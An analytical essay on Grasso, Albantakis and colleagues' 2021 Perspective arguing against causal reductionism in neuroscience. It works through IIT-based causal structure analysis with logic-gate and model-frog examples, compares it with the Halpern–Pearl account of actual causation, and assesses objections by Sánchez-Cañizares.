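# "Causal Reductionism and Causal Structures": The Argument of Grasso, Albantakis, Lang and Tononi

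## What the paper claims and what it argues against

In *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021) argue that a list of what caused each neuron in a brain to fire or stay silent is not a complete account of what caused what in that brain. They argue that two or more neurons together can have a cause and an effect that none of them has alone, which a neuron-by-neuron account will miss.

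The article appeared online in *Nature Neuroscience* on 23 September 2021 and in the journal's October issue (volume 24, pages 1348–1355). It is a Perspective, a format for arguing a position, and the authors made no brain recordings for it. They specify the wiring of a simulated frog with a handful of neurons, then calculate its causes and effects. The article could therefore show, at most, that causes of the kind they describe are possible and that a neuron-by-neuron account would overlook them if they existed, but not that a real brain contains them.

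Giulio Tononi, the last author, is a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who originated integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness. Larissa Albantakis, in the same department, led the earlier technical work that produced the paper's method. Matteo Grasso, the first author, trained as a philosopher before joining Tononi's group, according to his university page (*Matteo Grasso, PhD*). Jonathan Lang is the third author.

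### Causal reductionism

Grasso and his co-authors argue against what they call causal reductionism, the belief that a full account of a system's elementary mechanisms leaves "no room for additional causes". In a brain the elementary mechanisms would be neurons, though the definition would also allow atoms.

Causal reductionism is intuitive. Suppose neurons A and B both fire, and each firing has a cause. A further cause of "A and B firing together" seems redundant, because the joint firing isn't a third event that needs its own cause.

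Philosophers know a close relative of this thought as the causal exclusion argument, which Jaegwon Kim developed against the view that mental properties are real causes and yet distinct from physical ones. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sets out the version in Kim's 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*. In outline it runs:

1. Suppose that one mental property, M, causes another, M*. Thirst, say, causes an intention to drink.
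2. Each of them depends on a physical property. M has the physical base P, and M* has the physical base P*. There can be no difference in the mental property without some difference in its base.
3. Since P* is enough to fix M*, M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*.
4. P is already a sufficient cause of P*.
5. A sufficient cause at one level excludes a separate sufficient cause at another.
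6. So M does not cause P*, and therefore does not cause M* either, unless M simply is P.

Most of the dispute is over step 5. Step 4 relies on the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) entry calls Completeness. Completeness alone does not rule out M, because an effect might have two sufficient causes. Kim also needs the premise that behaviour does not systematically have two. Some philosophers reply that double causation is harmless when the two causes are as closely connected as a mental state and its physical base.

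Block rejects step 5 for a different reason. If lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, then physiological causes exclude psychological ones, chemical causes exclude physiological ones, and so on down to fundamental physics. Block treats it as an open question whether physics has a bottom level. If it has none, the causes at every level are excluded and nothing causes anything. Block concludes that the principle must be wrong, because it is not an open question whether anything causes anything.

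Kim's argument does not fit the case of A and B perfectly. It concerns a mental property and the physical property that realizes it, whereas a pair of neurons is a whole made up of two parts. Block reports that Kim himself distinguished these two relations. It is also less obvious that a whole and its parts exclude each other as causes. In the encyclopedia's example, a man treads on somebody's toe, and nobody feels a need to choose between the man and his foot as the cause of the pain. The part of Kim's argument that carries over to the neurons is the idea in steps 4 and 5 that a sufficient set of causes at the lowest level leaves nothing for anything else to cause.

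Grasso and his co-authors take Francis Crick as their example from neuroscience. In the introduction to *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, Crick tells readers that their joys, memories and sense of free will are no more than the behaviour of a huge number of nerve cells, and adapts a line from *Alice*, "You're nothing but a pack of neurons." The slogan suits their purpose, but Crick goes on to define the reductionist approach as explaining a complex system by the behaviour of its parts *and their interactions with each other*. He compares the brain to a benzene molecule. The molecule's properties are not the sum of those of its twelve atoms, but chemists can still calculate them once they know how the atoms interact.

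Crick grants that neurons together do things that none does alone. His claim is about explanation, and it is hard to tell from the passage whether he would have refused to call a group of neurons a cause. In *Integrated Information is not Causation*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2023) turns this point into a general objection. He argues that reductionists have always counted the interactions among parts, and that the position Grasso and his colleagues attack leaves them out.

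"Causal Reductionism and Causal Structures" calls causal reductionism widespread in neuroscience. Ross and Bassett's *Causation in neuroscience* (2024) partly supports this. It finds that neuroscientists often use the word "mechanism" narrowly, for small-scale physical processes such as those in ion channels and synapses, and often pair this use with the assumption that lower-scale detail explains best. But it also finds a broader use, in phrases like "network mechanisms", that doesn't carry this assumption. And a neuroscientist who prefers small-scale explanations, and thinks ion channels are the best place to look, might still have no opinion on whether larger things cause anything.

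### Prediction, supervenience and causation

Grasso and his co-authors say the intuition about A and B is a confusion, because people who have it take prediction and supervenience to settle a question about causation.

Prediction here means working out a system's next state from its present state and the rules its units follow. The authors fully agree with the reductionist that if we can predict each neuron, we can predict the whole network with no extra work. Suppose the present state gives A a 90 per cent chance of firing at the next step and B an 80 per cent chance. Then both will fire with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. We can multiply the probabilities, without a separate rule for the pair, because in models of the kind they use, units influence one another only from one time step to the next and never within a step.

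Supervenience, the relation in step 2 of Kim's argument, means that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower level. The state of the pair AB supervenes on the states of A and B, since "both firing" cannot become "not both firing" unless at least one neuron changes. Grasso and colleagues also accept this. They posit no new forces and no behaviour that the parts don't determine. But supervenience relates two descriptions of a system at one moment, so it doesn't specify what happened a moment earlier to bring that state about.

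"Causal Reductionism and Causal Structures" treats causation as the ability to "take" or "make" a difference, which we establish by observing and manipulating the system. Something makes a difference when it affects something else, and takes one when it is affected. This conception is broadly interventionist. To learn whether A influences C, we set A to one state and then another and see how C responds, because just watching A and C rise and fall together could mislead us.

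*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the Perspective that separates prediction from causation. A single event topples the first domino in each of two identical, side-by-side rows. The fall of a domino in the left row then predicts the fall of the next domino in both rows, but causes only the one in its own row. If someone catches a domino in the left row, the right row still keeps falling.

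The domino example shows that prediction and causation differ, but a causal reductionist can accept all of it, because it is a case of successful prediction without causation. Tononi and colleagues need the opposite case, in which a cause is present even though prediction doesn't require it. They assert that such cases exist. By their account, a system may contain causes for A and for B but none for the pair AB, or a cause for the pair but none for A or B singly, even though a prediction for the pair always follows from predictions for its members. If they are right, we can't infer the causes of sets from the causes of single units and have to test for them. But the result depends on how we test, and the dominoes don't show which test to use.

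It also depends on accepting that such a test measures causation. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019) admit in *What Caused What?*, the technical paper behind the method, that no single account of causation is widely accepted. They add that earlier formal accounts rarely consider causes and effects made up of several variables, and that some exclude them. A reductionist who prefers one of those accounts has not obviously confused causation with prediction, and may just hold a different theory of causation. The charge of confusion applies only to someone whose sole reason for denying that AB has a cause is that A and B suffice to predict it.

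### Single units and sets of units

The authors use "mechanism" to mean a unit, or a set of units, in a particular state, considered as something that can have a cause and an effect. One neuron firing is a first-order mechanism. Two neurons firing, taken together, are a second-order mechanism, and "high-order" covers every set of two or more. ("Higher-order" theories of consciousness, which concern thoughts about one's own mental states, are unrelated.) Causal reductionists, as the authors describe them, accept only first-order mechanisms.

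A reductionist in this sense can accept causes made up of several neurons, so it is inexact to describe her view as saying that a brain contains only pairwise effects, one neuron acting on another. Suppose a neuron C fires only when A and B are both active. The cause of C's firing is then A and B jointly, which no pairwise link captures. The reductionist can still list this cause, because C is one unit and its firing is a first-order mechanism. A mechanism's order depends on how many units it contains, not on how many make up its cause or effect. The smallest thing she leaves out is a pair, such as A and B considered together as having a cause or an effect of their own.

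Order also differs from scale. A pair of neurons is described at the same grain as its members, while a brain region described by its average activity is a coarser item. An earlier paper from the same group, *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, argued against reductionism about scale, the conjecture that the micro level is causally complete and leaves no room for causation at a macro level. The 2021 Perspective briefly discusses scale, but its main argument concerns sets of units at a single level.

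### Where the method comes from, and what the authors set aside

The test for high-order causes comes from IIT. Tononi's theory starts from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being specific and being a unified whole, and turns each into a requirement on the physical system that underlies the experience. It then identifies the experience with the system's cause–effect structure, which consists of all the irreducible causes and effects that the system's subsets specify within it, and the overlaps among them. Working out this structure requires testing whether each subset constrains the system's past and future more than its parts do separately. In IIT, the test covers potential causes and effects, meaning what a system in a given state *could* have come from and could lead to. Albantakis and colleagues adapted it to actual causation, which concerns what in fact caused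 what when one particular state followed another, and Grasso and his co-authors apply this version to their frogs.

Grasso et al. also limit their claims to a biological and functional framework and do not ask whether their example systems are "intrinsic entities". In IIT, an intrinsic entity exists for itself and not merely for an outside observer. For Tononi, this means it is conscious, however minimally, which excludes bodies and rocks.

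The restriction matters because Tononi and colleagues drop it in the 2022 essay. There they hold that only intrinsic entities can properly cause anything, so that a rock crashing into an empty car is "dust causing dust". They also reverse Kim's exclusion argument, holding that when a large conscious entity exists, the neurons that support it do not also exist as entities in their own right. A reader can reject all of that and still accept the 2021 thesis, which needs only the claim that a set of neurons can take or make a difference irreducible to the differences its members take or make. The thesis depends more on IIT's formal side, because Albantakis and colleagues took the requirements that decide what counts as irreducible, and which of several candidate causes is *the* cause, from the theory of consciousness. A critic who doubts those requirements as part of that theory has the same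 reasons to doubt them in an account of causation.

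## How the method finds what caused what

Albantakis and colleagues turn five principles of IIT into requirements on causes and effects. The events must have happened (realization). Both single units and sets of units can be causes or effects (composition). An event must raise the probability of its cause or effect (information), and a whole set must raise it more than the set's parts do (integration). An event has at most one cause and one effect (exclusion). Causal structure analysis applies these requirements to a single step of a network's activity.

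### The procedure

The analysis starts from a network whose units follow known rules. For each possible state of the network, we need the probability of each unit's state one time step later if we put the network into that state ourselves. We then pick one step that actually occurred, from the network's state at t−1 to its state at t.

Any set of units at time t, in the state it took, is a mechanism that may have a cause, and any set of units at t−1 is a candidate for that cause. Two units give three sets at each time, namely each unit singly and the pair. Write y for the mechanism and x for the candidate cause, each in its actual state. The cause information is

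ρc = log₂ [ π(x | y) / π(x) ]

Here π(x | y) is the probability that the candidate was in state x, given that the mechanism is in state y. The baseline π(x) is the probability of x when we know nothing about the mechanism. The analysis treats all possible earlier states as equally likely, so π(x) is 1/2 for one on–off unit, 1/4 for two and 1/8 for three. The logarithm expresses the result in bits. At 1 bit, y doubles the probability of x. At 0 bits, y leaves that probability unchanged, and a negative value disqualifies x as a cause.

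To calculate π(x | y), we average over all possible states of any inputs the mechanism has outside the candidate, again with equal weights. If the mechanism contains several units, we calculate a distribution over the candidate's states for each unit separately, multiply these distributions, and rescale the product so that it sums to 1.

Causal strength then compares the whole mechanism with its parts:

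αc = log₂ [ π(x | y) / π(x | y)ₘᵢₚ ]

To get the denominator, we split the mechanism into parts and give each part its own share of the candidate cause. Each part may constrain only its own share. There are usually several such partitions, and we use the one that lowers the probability of x the least, which IIT calls the minimum information partition (MIP). If even this partition lowers the probability of x, αc is positive and the mechanism is irreducible. A single unit has no parts, so its only partition cuts it off from the candidate entirely, and αc equals ρc.

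The same tests apply to effects. With x as the mechanism and y as its candidate effect, ρe = log₂ [π(y | x) / π(y)] and αe = log₂ [π(y | x) / π(y | x)ₘᵢₚ]. The baseline π(y) now depends on what the later units compute. For instance, a two-input AND gate turns on after only one of the four possible input states, so its baseline probability of being on is 1/4.

The last step is to select causes and effects under the one-cause rule. Each mechanism has at most one actual cause, the candidate with the highest αc, and at most one actual effect, the candidate with the highest αe. If a candidate ties with a smaller set inside it, the method selects the smaller set. If two candidates tie and neither contains the other, the method leaves undetermined which one is the actual cause. A mechanism may also have no actual cause. In one of the paper's examples, a slightly noisy unit normally copies A. If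 A is on and the unit turns off, nothing in the network made that outcome more likely, so it has no actual cause there.

The rule applies to each mechanism separately. A pair of units can therefore have a cause while each member also has its own.

### Three gates

Suppose units A and B are both on, and one time step later a third unit, which receives input from both, is also on. The third unit could be an AND gate, an OR gate or an XNOR gate, which comes on when its two inputs match. The same sequence of events has different causes depending on which gate it is.

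| Gate | Input states that turn it on | Both inputs on, given the output | One given input on, given the output | Actual cause of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 of 4 | 1, up from 1/4 (2 bits) | 1, up from 1/2 (1 bit) | The pair |
| OR | 3 of 4 | 1/3, up from 1/4 (0.415 bits) | 2/3, up from 1/2 (0.415 bits) | A or B, undetermined |
| XNOR | 2 of 4 | 1/2, up from 1/4 (1 bit) | 1/2, unchanged (0 bits) | The pair |

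For the AND gate, the pair of inputs scores 2 bits, more than the 1 bit for either input alone. For the OR gate, the pair scores the same as each input alone, so the method excludes it, which leaves A and B tied. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that one of them was the cause, but that nothing in the situation determines which.

On the effect side, A and B each raise the probability that the AND gate comes on from 1/4 to 1/2, an effect of 1 bit each. Together they raise it to 1, so the pair has a further irreducible effect of 1 bit. With the OR gate, either input alone guarantees the output, so the pair adds nothing. With the XNOR gate, neither input has an effect by itself, but the pair has an effect of 1 bit.

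Grasso and his co-authors use an XNOR gate in their box on prediction and causation. As Sánchez-Cañizares quotes them, they say that we cannot in general predict a neuron's next state from each of its inputs taken individually, and conclude that "high-order causation must be assessed in its own right". The gate supports this. If we know only that input A is on, the output is as likely to be off as on, and the same is true of input B, so the pair's effect can't be a sum of its members' effects.

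But the AND gate is a better example of causation that isn't needed for prediction. Albantakis and colleagues grant that the pair's effect is redundant for prediction, since anyone who knows that A and B are both on can already infer the output. They still count it as an effect because the two inputs together constrain the gate more than either does alone.

In all three cases the output is a single unit, so a causal reductionist misses only the pair's effect. She can also miss a pair's *cause*, but only in a network with at least two units at the later time.

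### A pair with a cause of its own

The paper's main example has two units, an OR gate and an AND gate. Each receives input from itself and the other. At t−1 the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off (written 10), and the network stays in that state at t.

We start with the single units. If the OR gate is on, the earlier state must have been 10, 01 or 11, and each gets a probability of 1/3. The OR gate was on in two of these three states, so the probability that it was on earlier is 2/3, up from 1/2. Its earlier state is therefore the actual cause of its later one, with a strength of 0.415 bits. By the same reasoning, the AND gate's earlier state is the cause of its being off, also with a strength of 0.415 bits.

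The AND gate is off if the earlier state was 00, 10 or 01. Only 10, the actual earlier state, and 01 are compatible with both gates' later states, so each gets a probability of 0.5 when we multiply the two gates' distributions and rescale.

The least damaging partition lets each gate constrain only its own earlier state. The probability of 10 is then 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444, and

αc = log₂ (0.5 / 0.444) = 0.17 bits.

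The pair is irreducible, and state 10 at t−1 is its actual cause.

In the forward direction, the same pair is reducible. If the OR gate is on at t−1, it will certainly be on at t, whatever the AND gate does. If the AND gate is off, it will certainly stay off. The two gates taken separately already make the next state certain, so taking them together adds nothing, and αe = log₂ (1/1) = 0. PyPhi's *Actual Causation*, a tutorial for the software that carries out these analyses, gives the same results, with five causal links for this step: a cause and an effect for each gate at 0.415 bits each, and a cause for the pair at 0.17 bits.

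Albantakis and colleagues compare this with a network in which the OR gate and the AND gate have separate inputs. Each gate has the same kind of cause as before, but the pair has none. The partition has no shared constraint to remove, so the probability of the relevant earlier state is 0.444 both before and after it. The second-order link therefore shows that the two gates share inputs, which they say would "otherwise remain undetected". A list of single-unit causes would certainly omit it, but running the analysis requires knowing how each gate responds to every input, and a reductionist who knows that already knows that the inputs are shared.

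A network with two XNOR gates shows this more clearly. Units A, B and C are all on. Gate D compares A with B, gate E compares B with C, and both gates come on. The cause of D being on is that A and B were both on, and the cause of E being on is that B and C were both on. The pair DE has all three inputs as its cause, and the formula gives this cause a strength of 1 bit. Albantakis and colleagues interpret it as the fact that A, B and C were in the same state, which neither gate's own cause captures.

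That is true of each gate's cause taken alone. But if A matched B and B matched C, then all three matched. The method's arithmetic works the same way, because the distribution for any set of later units is a product of the distributions for its members. So a positive αc shows only what we could already work out from the single units. It measures how much we lose by letting each unit constrain only its own share of the inputs. A reductionist could accept every number here and still deny that αc measures an additional cause.

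### The Halpern–Pearl alternative

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008), the most influential formal account of actual causation, builds on the "but for" test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when the outcome had a backup cause. If two arsonists each drop a match and either match alone would burn down the forest, the forest still burns when we take away one of them.

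Halpern and Pearl therefore allow the test to assume contingencies, such as that the second match was never lit. Further conditions prevent a contingency from interfering with the process that actually produced the outcome, and exclude irrelevant events from the cause. Under this definition, each match is a cause, whether one match would have been enough (OR) or the fire needed both (AND).

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightens the rule so that other variables may be held fixed only at the values they actually had. In the AND case, each match is still a cause, because without it there would have been no fire. In the OR case, only removing both matches would have prevented the fire, so the pair is the cause. Causal structure analysis gives the reverse result, with the pair as the cause for AND and a single input as the cause for OR.

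The reversal arises because Halpern's definition identifies what would have had to be different to prevent the outcome, while causal structure analysis identifies the earlier state that the outcome most strongly indicates. For a simple model neuron that fires when at least *k* of its inputs are active, Albantakis and colleagues prove that this state always consists of exactly *k* active inputs. Suppose such a neuron has four inputs, needs three of them active to fire, and has exactly three active. Under Halpern's definition, each active input is a cause by itself, whereas under causal structure analysis the three together are the one cause.

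The accounts also disagree about XNOR. With both inputs on, switching either one off would have turned the output off, so both are causes under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. Switching one input of an XNOR gate always changes the output, whatever the state of the other input. Causal structure analysis gives A zero bits because it averages over B's states. When A is on, the gate is on if B is on and off if B is off, and these two cases cancel out. Albantakis and colleagues argue that the average better reflects a gate that responds to a relation between its inputs. But if "making a difference" means that changing the input changes the output, then A made a difference.

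The two accounts differ less sharply over joint events than one might expect, because Halpern and Pearl also let any logical combination of events be the thing caused. On their account, "OR on and AND off" in the two-gate network has two separate causes, the OR gate's earlier state and the AND gate's earlier state, which are just the causes of the two conjuncts. Their account doesn't test whether the joint event has a cause beyond those of its members.

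It also doesn't measure causal strength, since an event either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, by which each voter for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Causal structure analysis, however, cannot directly represent some cases that the contingency accounts handle well. In one, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock to arrive breaks it, but the second would have broken it otherwise.

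Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and that we can at best hope to show that one is useful. Albantakis and colleagues want more than usefulness. They complain that contingency definitions have grown by patching one counterexample after another, and they prefer to start from general principles. But it is unclear why a reader who doesn't already accept those principles should give their verdict on AND and OR more weight than Halpern's.

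### Choices that affect the results, and the limit on size

The causal strengths depend heavily on weighting all input states equally. If B in the XNOR example is on 90 per cent of the time, and we weight its states accordingly, the probability that the output is on when A is on becomes 0.9 instead of 0.5. A alone then has an effect of 0.85 bits, and the pair's irreducible effect falls from 1 bit to 0.15. Albantakis and colleagues reject such weights on principle. They argue that how likely a state was beforehand has no bearing on what it caused once it occurred, and that the same gate with the same inputs should have the same causes in any surroundings. This is reasonable, but it means that the strengths describe how a unit would respond across all conceivable inputs, including ones it may never receive.

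Results also depend on which units the analyst treats as fixed background. Albantakis and colleagues and Halpern both discuss a story in which a prisoner can die in two ways. B can shoot him with a gun that A has loaded, or C can load and fire a gun himself. A loads, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Causal structure analysis sensibly identifies C's shot as the one cause of death. But it also finds that A's loading has an actual effect on the death, because it averages over whether B shoots. That effect disappears if we fix B's not shooting as background. For the model neuron with three of its four inputs active, fixing the inactive input doesn't change the cause but raises its strength from 1.68 to 3 bits.

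Because the method multiplies separate distributions, it does not credit a mechanism with correlations that come from shared inputs. But the resulting distributions can include impossible states. In the OR–AND network, for example, the effect-side baseline assigns a probability of 1/16 to the OR gate being off while the AND gate is on, which can never happen.

In the AND case, A, B and the pair all have positive strength, so without the one-cause rule the output would have three causes. Albantakis and colleagues think it illogical to accept any combination of the three, but Sánchez-Cañizares sees no reason to exclude causes at several levels.

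The method assumes a complete causal model. It needs the probability of every transition, including those from states nobody has observed, and it allows no influences within a time step. It covers direct causes over one step, and the authors leave open how to treat the intermediate events in a longer chain.

Even with a perfect model, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable as units are added. Ten units have 1,023 non-empty subsets, which makes over a million pairings of a mechanism with a candidate cause, and most of them require a search through partitions. Twenty units make about a trillion pairings. Shortcuts carry risks. According to PyPhi, one simpler way of partitioning, used in an earlier version of IIT, gives incorrect results here. On the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Actual Causation* page, the authors' laboratory reports that the full analysis works only for rather small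 neural networks so far, and that it hopes to use artificial networks to develop practical approximations.

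## The model frogs and whether they refute reductionism

Grasso and his co-authors make their case with three kinds of model frog. The frogs eat bugs, which can appear on the left or the right, and super-bugs eat the frogs. A frog should jump on a bug but over a super-bug.

As Sánchez-Cañizares describes the wiring, F2 and F3 frogs each have a left, a centre and a right sensor (SL, SC and SR). Both have a neuron, CL, that fires for left-bugs and another, CR, that fires for right-bugs. Only F3 frogs have a third neuron, CC, that detects super-bugs. In F2 frogs, CL and CR fire together when a super-bug appears and the frog jumps over it, so F2 does as well as F3 with one fewer neuron.

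F1 frogs have two sensors and one central neuron, and come in two varieties. A left-F1's neuron fires only when its left sensor does, and a right-F1's only when its right sensor does. Neither can recognise a super-bug. But if a left-F1 and a right-F1 sit side by side in front of one, the left-F1 jumps left, the right-F1 jumps right, and both escape by luck.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

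1. F2 and F3 frogs both detect super-bugs, and escape because they do.
2. A causal reductionist accepts only single neurons as mechanisms. In F3 she finds a neuron, CC, that fired because of the super-bug. In F2 she finds one neuron that responded to the left side and one that responded to the right, but nothing that responded to the super-bug as such.
3. She would say the same about two F1 frogs side by side, so she can't tell F2's skill from their luck.
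4. Her account is therefore incomplete.
5. It is also incoherent, because she accepts single neurons as irreducible mechanisms and rejects the pair CLCR, which passes the same test.

Causal structure analysis is supposed to do better. Grasso and his colleagues report that it finds an irreducible mechanism for detecting and avoiding super-bugs in F2 and F3 frogs, but none in a pair of F1 frogs. The F2 result matters most, and it depends on wiring details that the story about bugs and super-bugs doesn't specify. PyPhi's *examples* page lists the paper's frog as a ready-made network, but a smaller circuit is enough to show this dependence.

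### How the wiring decides the result

The following circuit is an illustration, not the one in the paper. Neuron CL takes input from sensors SL and SC, and neuron CR takes input from SC and SR, so each neuron has one sensor of its own and they share the central sensor, SC. All three sensors are on, and both neurons fire.

Suppose first that both neurons are OR gates. CL's firing raises the probability that SC was on from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does CR's. To combine them, we multiply the two distributions, which gives 4/9 for "on" and 1/9 for "off", and rescale to get 0.8 for "on". The least damaging partition lets only one of the neurons constrain SC, which leaves 2/3. So

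αc = log₂ (0.8 / 0.667) = 0.26 bits,

and the pair has a cause of its own, the shared sensor. No other set of sensors scores above zero. That includes all three together, the pattern a super-bug produces. The pair gives this pattern a probability of 0.2, slightly less than the 0.222 that the two neurons give it when each constrains only its own share.

If both neurons are AND gates, CL's firing makes it certain that SL and SC were on, and CR's firing makes it certain that SR was on. Considering the neurons together adds nothing to this, so αc is 0. αc is also 0 whenever the neurons share no sensor, whatever rule they follow.

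| Rule for each neuron | Cause of CL's firing | Cause of the pair's firing |
|---|---|---|
| OR | SL or SC, undetermined (0.415 bits) | SC (0.26 bits) |
| AND | SL and SC together (2 bits) | None |
| Copies its private sensor | SL (1 bit) | None |
| XNOR | SL and SC together (1 bit) | All three sensors (1 bit) |

The XNOR row repeats the earlier result for two gates that compare neighbouring inputs. XNOR gates give the pair the strongest cause, but a frog with them would function very badly, because both neurons would also fire when nothing was in front of it.

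Whether each of these rules would let a frog tell bugs from super-bugs depends on what the centre sensor, SC, responds to. Suppose SC comes on only for super-bugs, and a left-bug turns on SL alone. OR gates then work well, and the pair's cause, SC being on, is a reliable sign of a super-bug, as Grasso and his colleagues would want. But a frog whose neurons ignore SC and copy their private sensors works equally well. The two frogs would behave identically towards every animal they met, yet the pair has a cause only in the frog with OR gates.

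Now suppose that a left-bug covers SL and SC, and a right-bug covers SC and SR. OR gates no longer work, because every bug turns on the shared sensor and sets off both neurons. To get the behaviour right in this circuit, each neuron must either be an AND gate or copy its private sensor, and in both cases αc for the pair is 0.

A frog can therefore distinguish super-bugs perfectly, by the joint firing of CL and CR, without the pair having an irreducible cause. This weakens the link between premises 1 and 5, because premise 1 is convincing on the strength of F2's behaviour, whereas premise 5 depends on how F2's neurons share their inputs. Grasso et al. can fairly answer that causes should depend on the mechanism as well as the behaviour, as they do for AND and OR gates. But then they cannot also say, as they do, that the reductionist "ends up missing obvious causes", because nobody could tell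 from watching F2 escape whether its pair had a cause.

Another awkward feature of the OR circuit is that the sensor the method identifies as the pair's actual cause made no difference to whether the frog escaped. If SC had been off during this encounter, SL would still have set off CL and SR would still have set off CR.

Effects also depend on wiring. If CL drives only the left muscle and CR only the right one, the pair has no irreducible effect, even if jumping over the super-bug requires both muscles. In Sánchez-Cañizares's account of F2, CL and CR together cause the activation of both muscles. For the method to give the same result, at least one muscle must receive input from both neurons and, unlike an OR gate, respond differently when both fire than when only one does.

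### Whether the reductionist leaves out interactions

Sánchez-Cañizares's main objection to premises 2 and 3 is that reductionists have always counted interactions. These include non-linear interactions, so a reductionist is not surprised when small causes combine to produce an effect that none would have had alone.

He borrows a distinction from Moreno and Mossio's 2015 work on causation in biology. A whole can have causal powers that its parts lack when we consider them as an unstructured collection, but it doesn't follow that the whole has powers beyond those of the same parts *in their actual arrangement*. In the frogs' case, F2 has causal powers that CL and CR lack as an unstructured collection, but none beyond those of CL and CR wired in this particular way.

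Premise 3 is false for this reductionist, because she can see that F2's two neurons belong to one network and that the neurons of two F1 frogs do not. The paper's own circuit is why I don't go further than Sánchez-Cañizares here, but in the illustration the premise fails even for a reductionist who lists only the cause of each single neuron.

In both the OR and AND circuits, CL has a different cause, with a different strength, than when it copies a private sensor as an F1 neuron does. Only the copying circuit matches two F1 frogs neuron for neuron, and causal structure analysis reveals no joint cause in that circuit either.

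Albantakis and colleagues have already published part of a reply, pointing out that someone who knows all of a network's wiring and states does not automatically know what caused what. Their example is AlphaGo, the neural network that beat human champions at Go. Its programmers could record every parameter and state, but it was still hard to say which part of the board had caused a particular move. By the same reasoning, a reductionist who points to F2's wiring has supplied the data for a causal analysis but has not yet done the analysis.

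The rest of the reply is a reconstruction. "The units and their interactions brought it about" is as true of the two F1 frogs' escape as it is of F2's. To separate skill from luck, the reductionist has to say which features of the wiring matter. She will presumably mention that F2's neurons respond to a common source and act jointly on the muscles, which seems to describe what Grasso and his colleagues call a second-order mechanism.

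This is a good reply to someone who will say only that "the whole arrangement did it". It is less effective against a reductionist who does the analysis in her own terms. She can say that SC helped to cause both CL's firing and CR's, and that CL and CR jointly caused each muscle to contract. Her account distinguishes F2 from two F1 frogs, and every effect in it still occurs in a single unit. She does not claim that "CL and CR both firing" is a further effect with its own cause, and the frogs give her no reason to unless she already accepts α as the test.

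Sánchez-Cañizares also gives the reductionist a more radical defence. She can say that frogs, and even neurons, are just convenient groupings of fundamental particles, and that only the particles and their interactions are causes. The frog example does not refute this view, but the view implies that CL is no more a cause than CLCR is. A neuroscientist who thinks that neurons are causes and pairs of neurons are not therefore cannot use this defence.

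The charge of incoherence is strongest against that neuroscientist. A neuron is a very large set of atoms. If she counts those atoms as one mechanism, she needs a reason not to count two neurons as one. Kim's exclusion argument doesn't give her one, since it counts against the neuron as well. She might answer that a neuron is more tightly bound than a pair of neurons, which is plausible, but then she needs a measure of how tightly a set is bound, and α is at least an attempt at one.

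### Information, causation and the one-cause rule

Sánchez-Cañizares raises a second objection, stated in his article's title, that integrated information is not causation. He argues that IIT simply equates the two, and asks which is supposed to explain the other. Does a system's integration cause its structure, or does the structure produce the integration? The reductionist will say that the structure produces the integration, and that the structure consists of basic units and their interactions.

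Much of this concerns Φ, IIT's measure of how integrated a whole system is, but the frog argument needs only α. And α is more than a correlation, because it comes from probabilities that describe what each unit does when we set its inputs ourselves. Those probabilities carry causal information, but the reductionist already accepts them.

On the cause side, the calculation also runs backwards in time, using Bayes' rule to infer the probable state of the sensors from the neurons' firing. The 0.8 in the OR circuit measures how strongly the two firings together *indicate* that SC was on. Two witnesses' reports of the same event also make it more probable than either report does alone, but we don't usually conclude that the two reports together have a cause beyond the causes of each. Perhaps the neurons are different, but the formula cannot show that they are. I think the objection succeeds in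 this narrower form.

The third dispute is over the one-cause rule, which Sánchez-Cañizares sees no reason to accept. He quotes Grasso and his colleagues as holding that "irreducible mechanisms do not exclude each other, but causes and effects do".

Albantakis and colleagues defend the rule as a way to avoid overdetermination, in which one event has several causes that would each have been enough. The rule comes from an earlier paper, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which set out the third version of IIT and states the rule as a postulate about a mechanism's cause "from the intrinsic perspective". That postulate doesn't justify applying the rule to the frogs, because the 2021 article sets aside whether its example systems have an intrinsic perspective.

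The rule needs a better defence, but the case against reductionism could still hold without it. In the OR circuit, SC is the only candidate cause of the pair with a positive score, so the rule has nothing to exclude. The rule matters more for single neurons, as in the earlier AND gate example.

The rule also exposes Grasso et al. to their own objection. They reject counting several causes for one mechanism, yet they count one cause for CL, another for CR and a third for CLCR. To the reductionist this is the same double counting. Grasso et al. would naturally answer that three mechanisms are three different things, each of which can have a cause, but this assumes that the pair is a third thing, which the reductionist denies.

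Sánchez-Cañizares also rejects reductionism, but for a different reason, which he takes from Aristotle's idea of formal causation. On his view, called nested hylomorphism, each level of organisation has a form that selects which of the many possible behaviours of the level below occurs. Integrated information can be a sign of such a form but is not the cause. If we accept forms as causes, the proposal would explain why a frog is one thing and two frogs are not. But it supplies no separate test for forms, so it doesn't help us decide whether a particular pair of neurons has one.

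### Sets of units and coarser scales

Sánchez-Cañizares treats the single elements in the frog argument as the basic level and the whole system as a higher level. Some of his objections, such as the complaint that IIT has no good reason to privilege one grain of description, apply to claims about scale, but CLCR is a set of units rather than a coarser unit.

In a box in their article, Grasso and his colleagues also claim that their kind of analysis can identify the macro levels that matter most for understanding a system, and that a reductionist cannot explain why some scales seem causally more relevant than others. These claims about scale neither imply nor follow from the claim that some pairs of neurons have causes of their own.

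In the AND circuit, the pair CLCR has no irreducible cause. But suppose we change only our description of the frog, replacing the two neurons with one coarse unit that counts as on only when both fire. This unit is on for just one of the eight possible sensor states, so its being on raises the probability that all three sensors were on from 1/8 to 1. It therefore has a cause of 3 bits, the same as a dedicated neuron like CC would have if it fired only when all three sensors were on.

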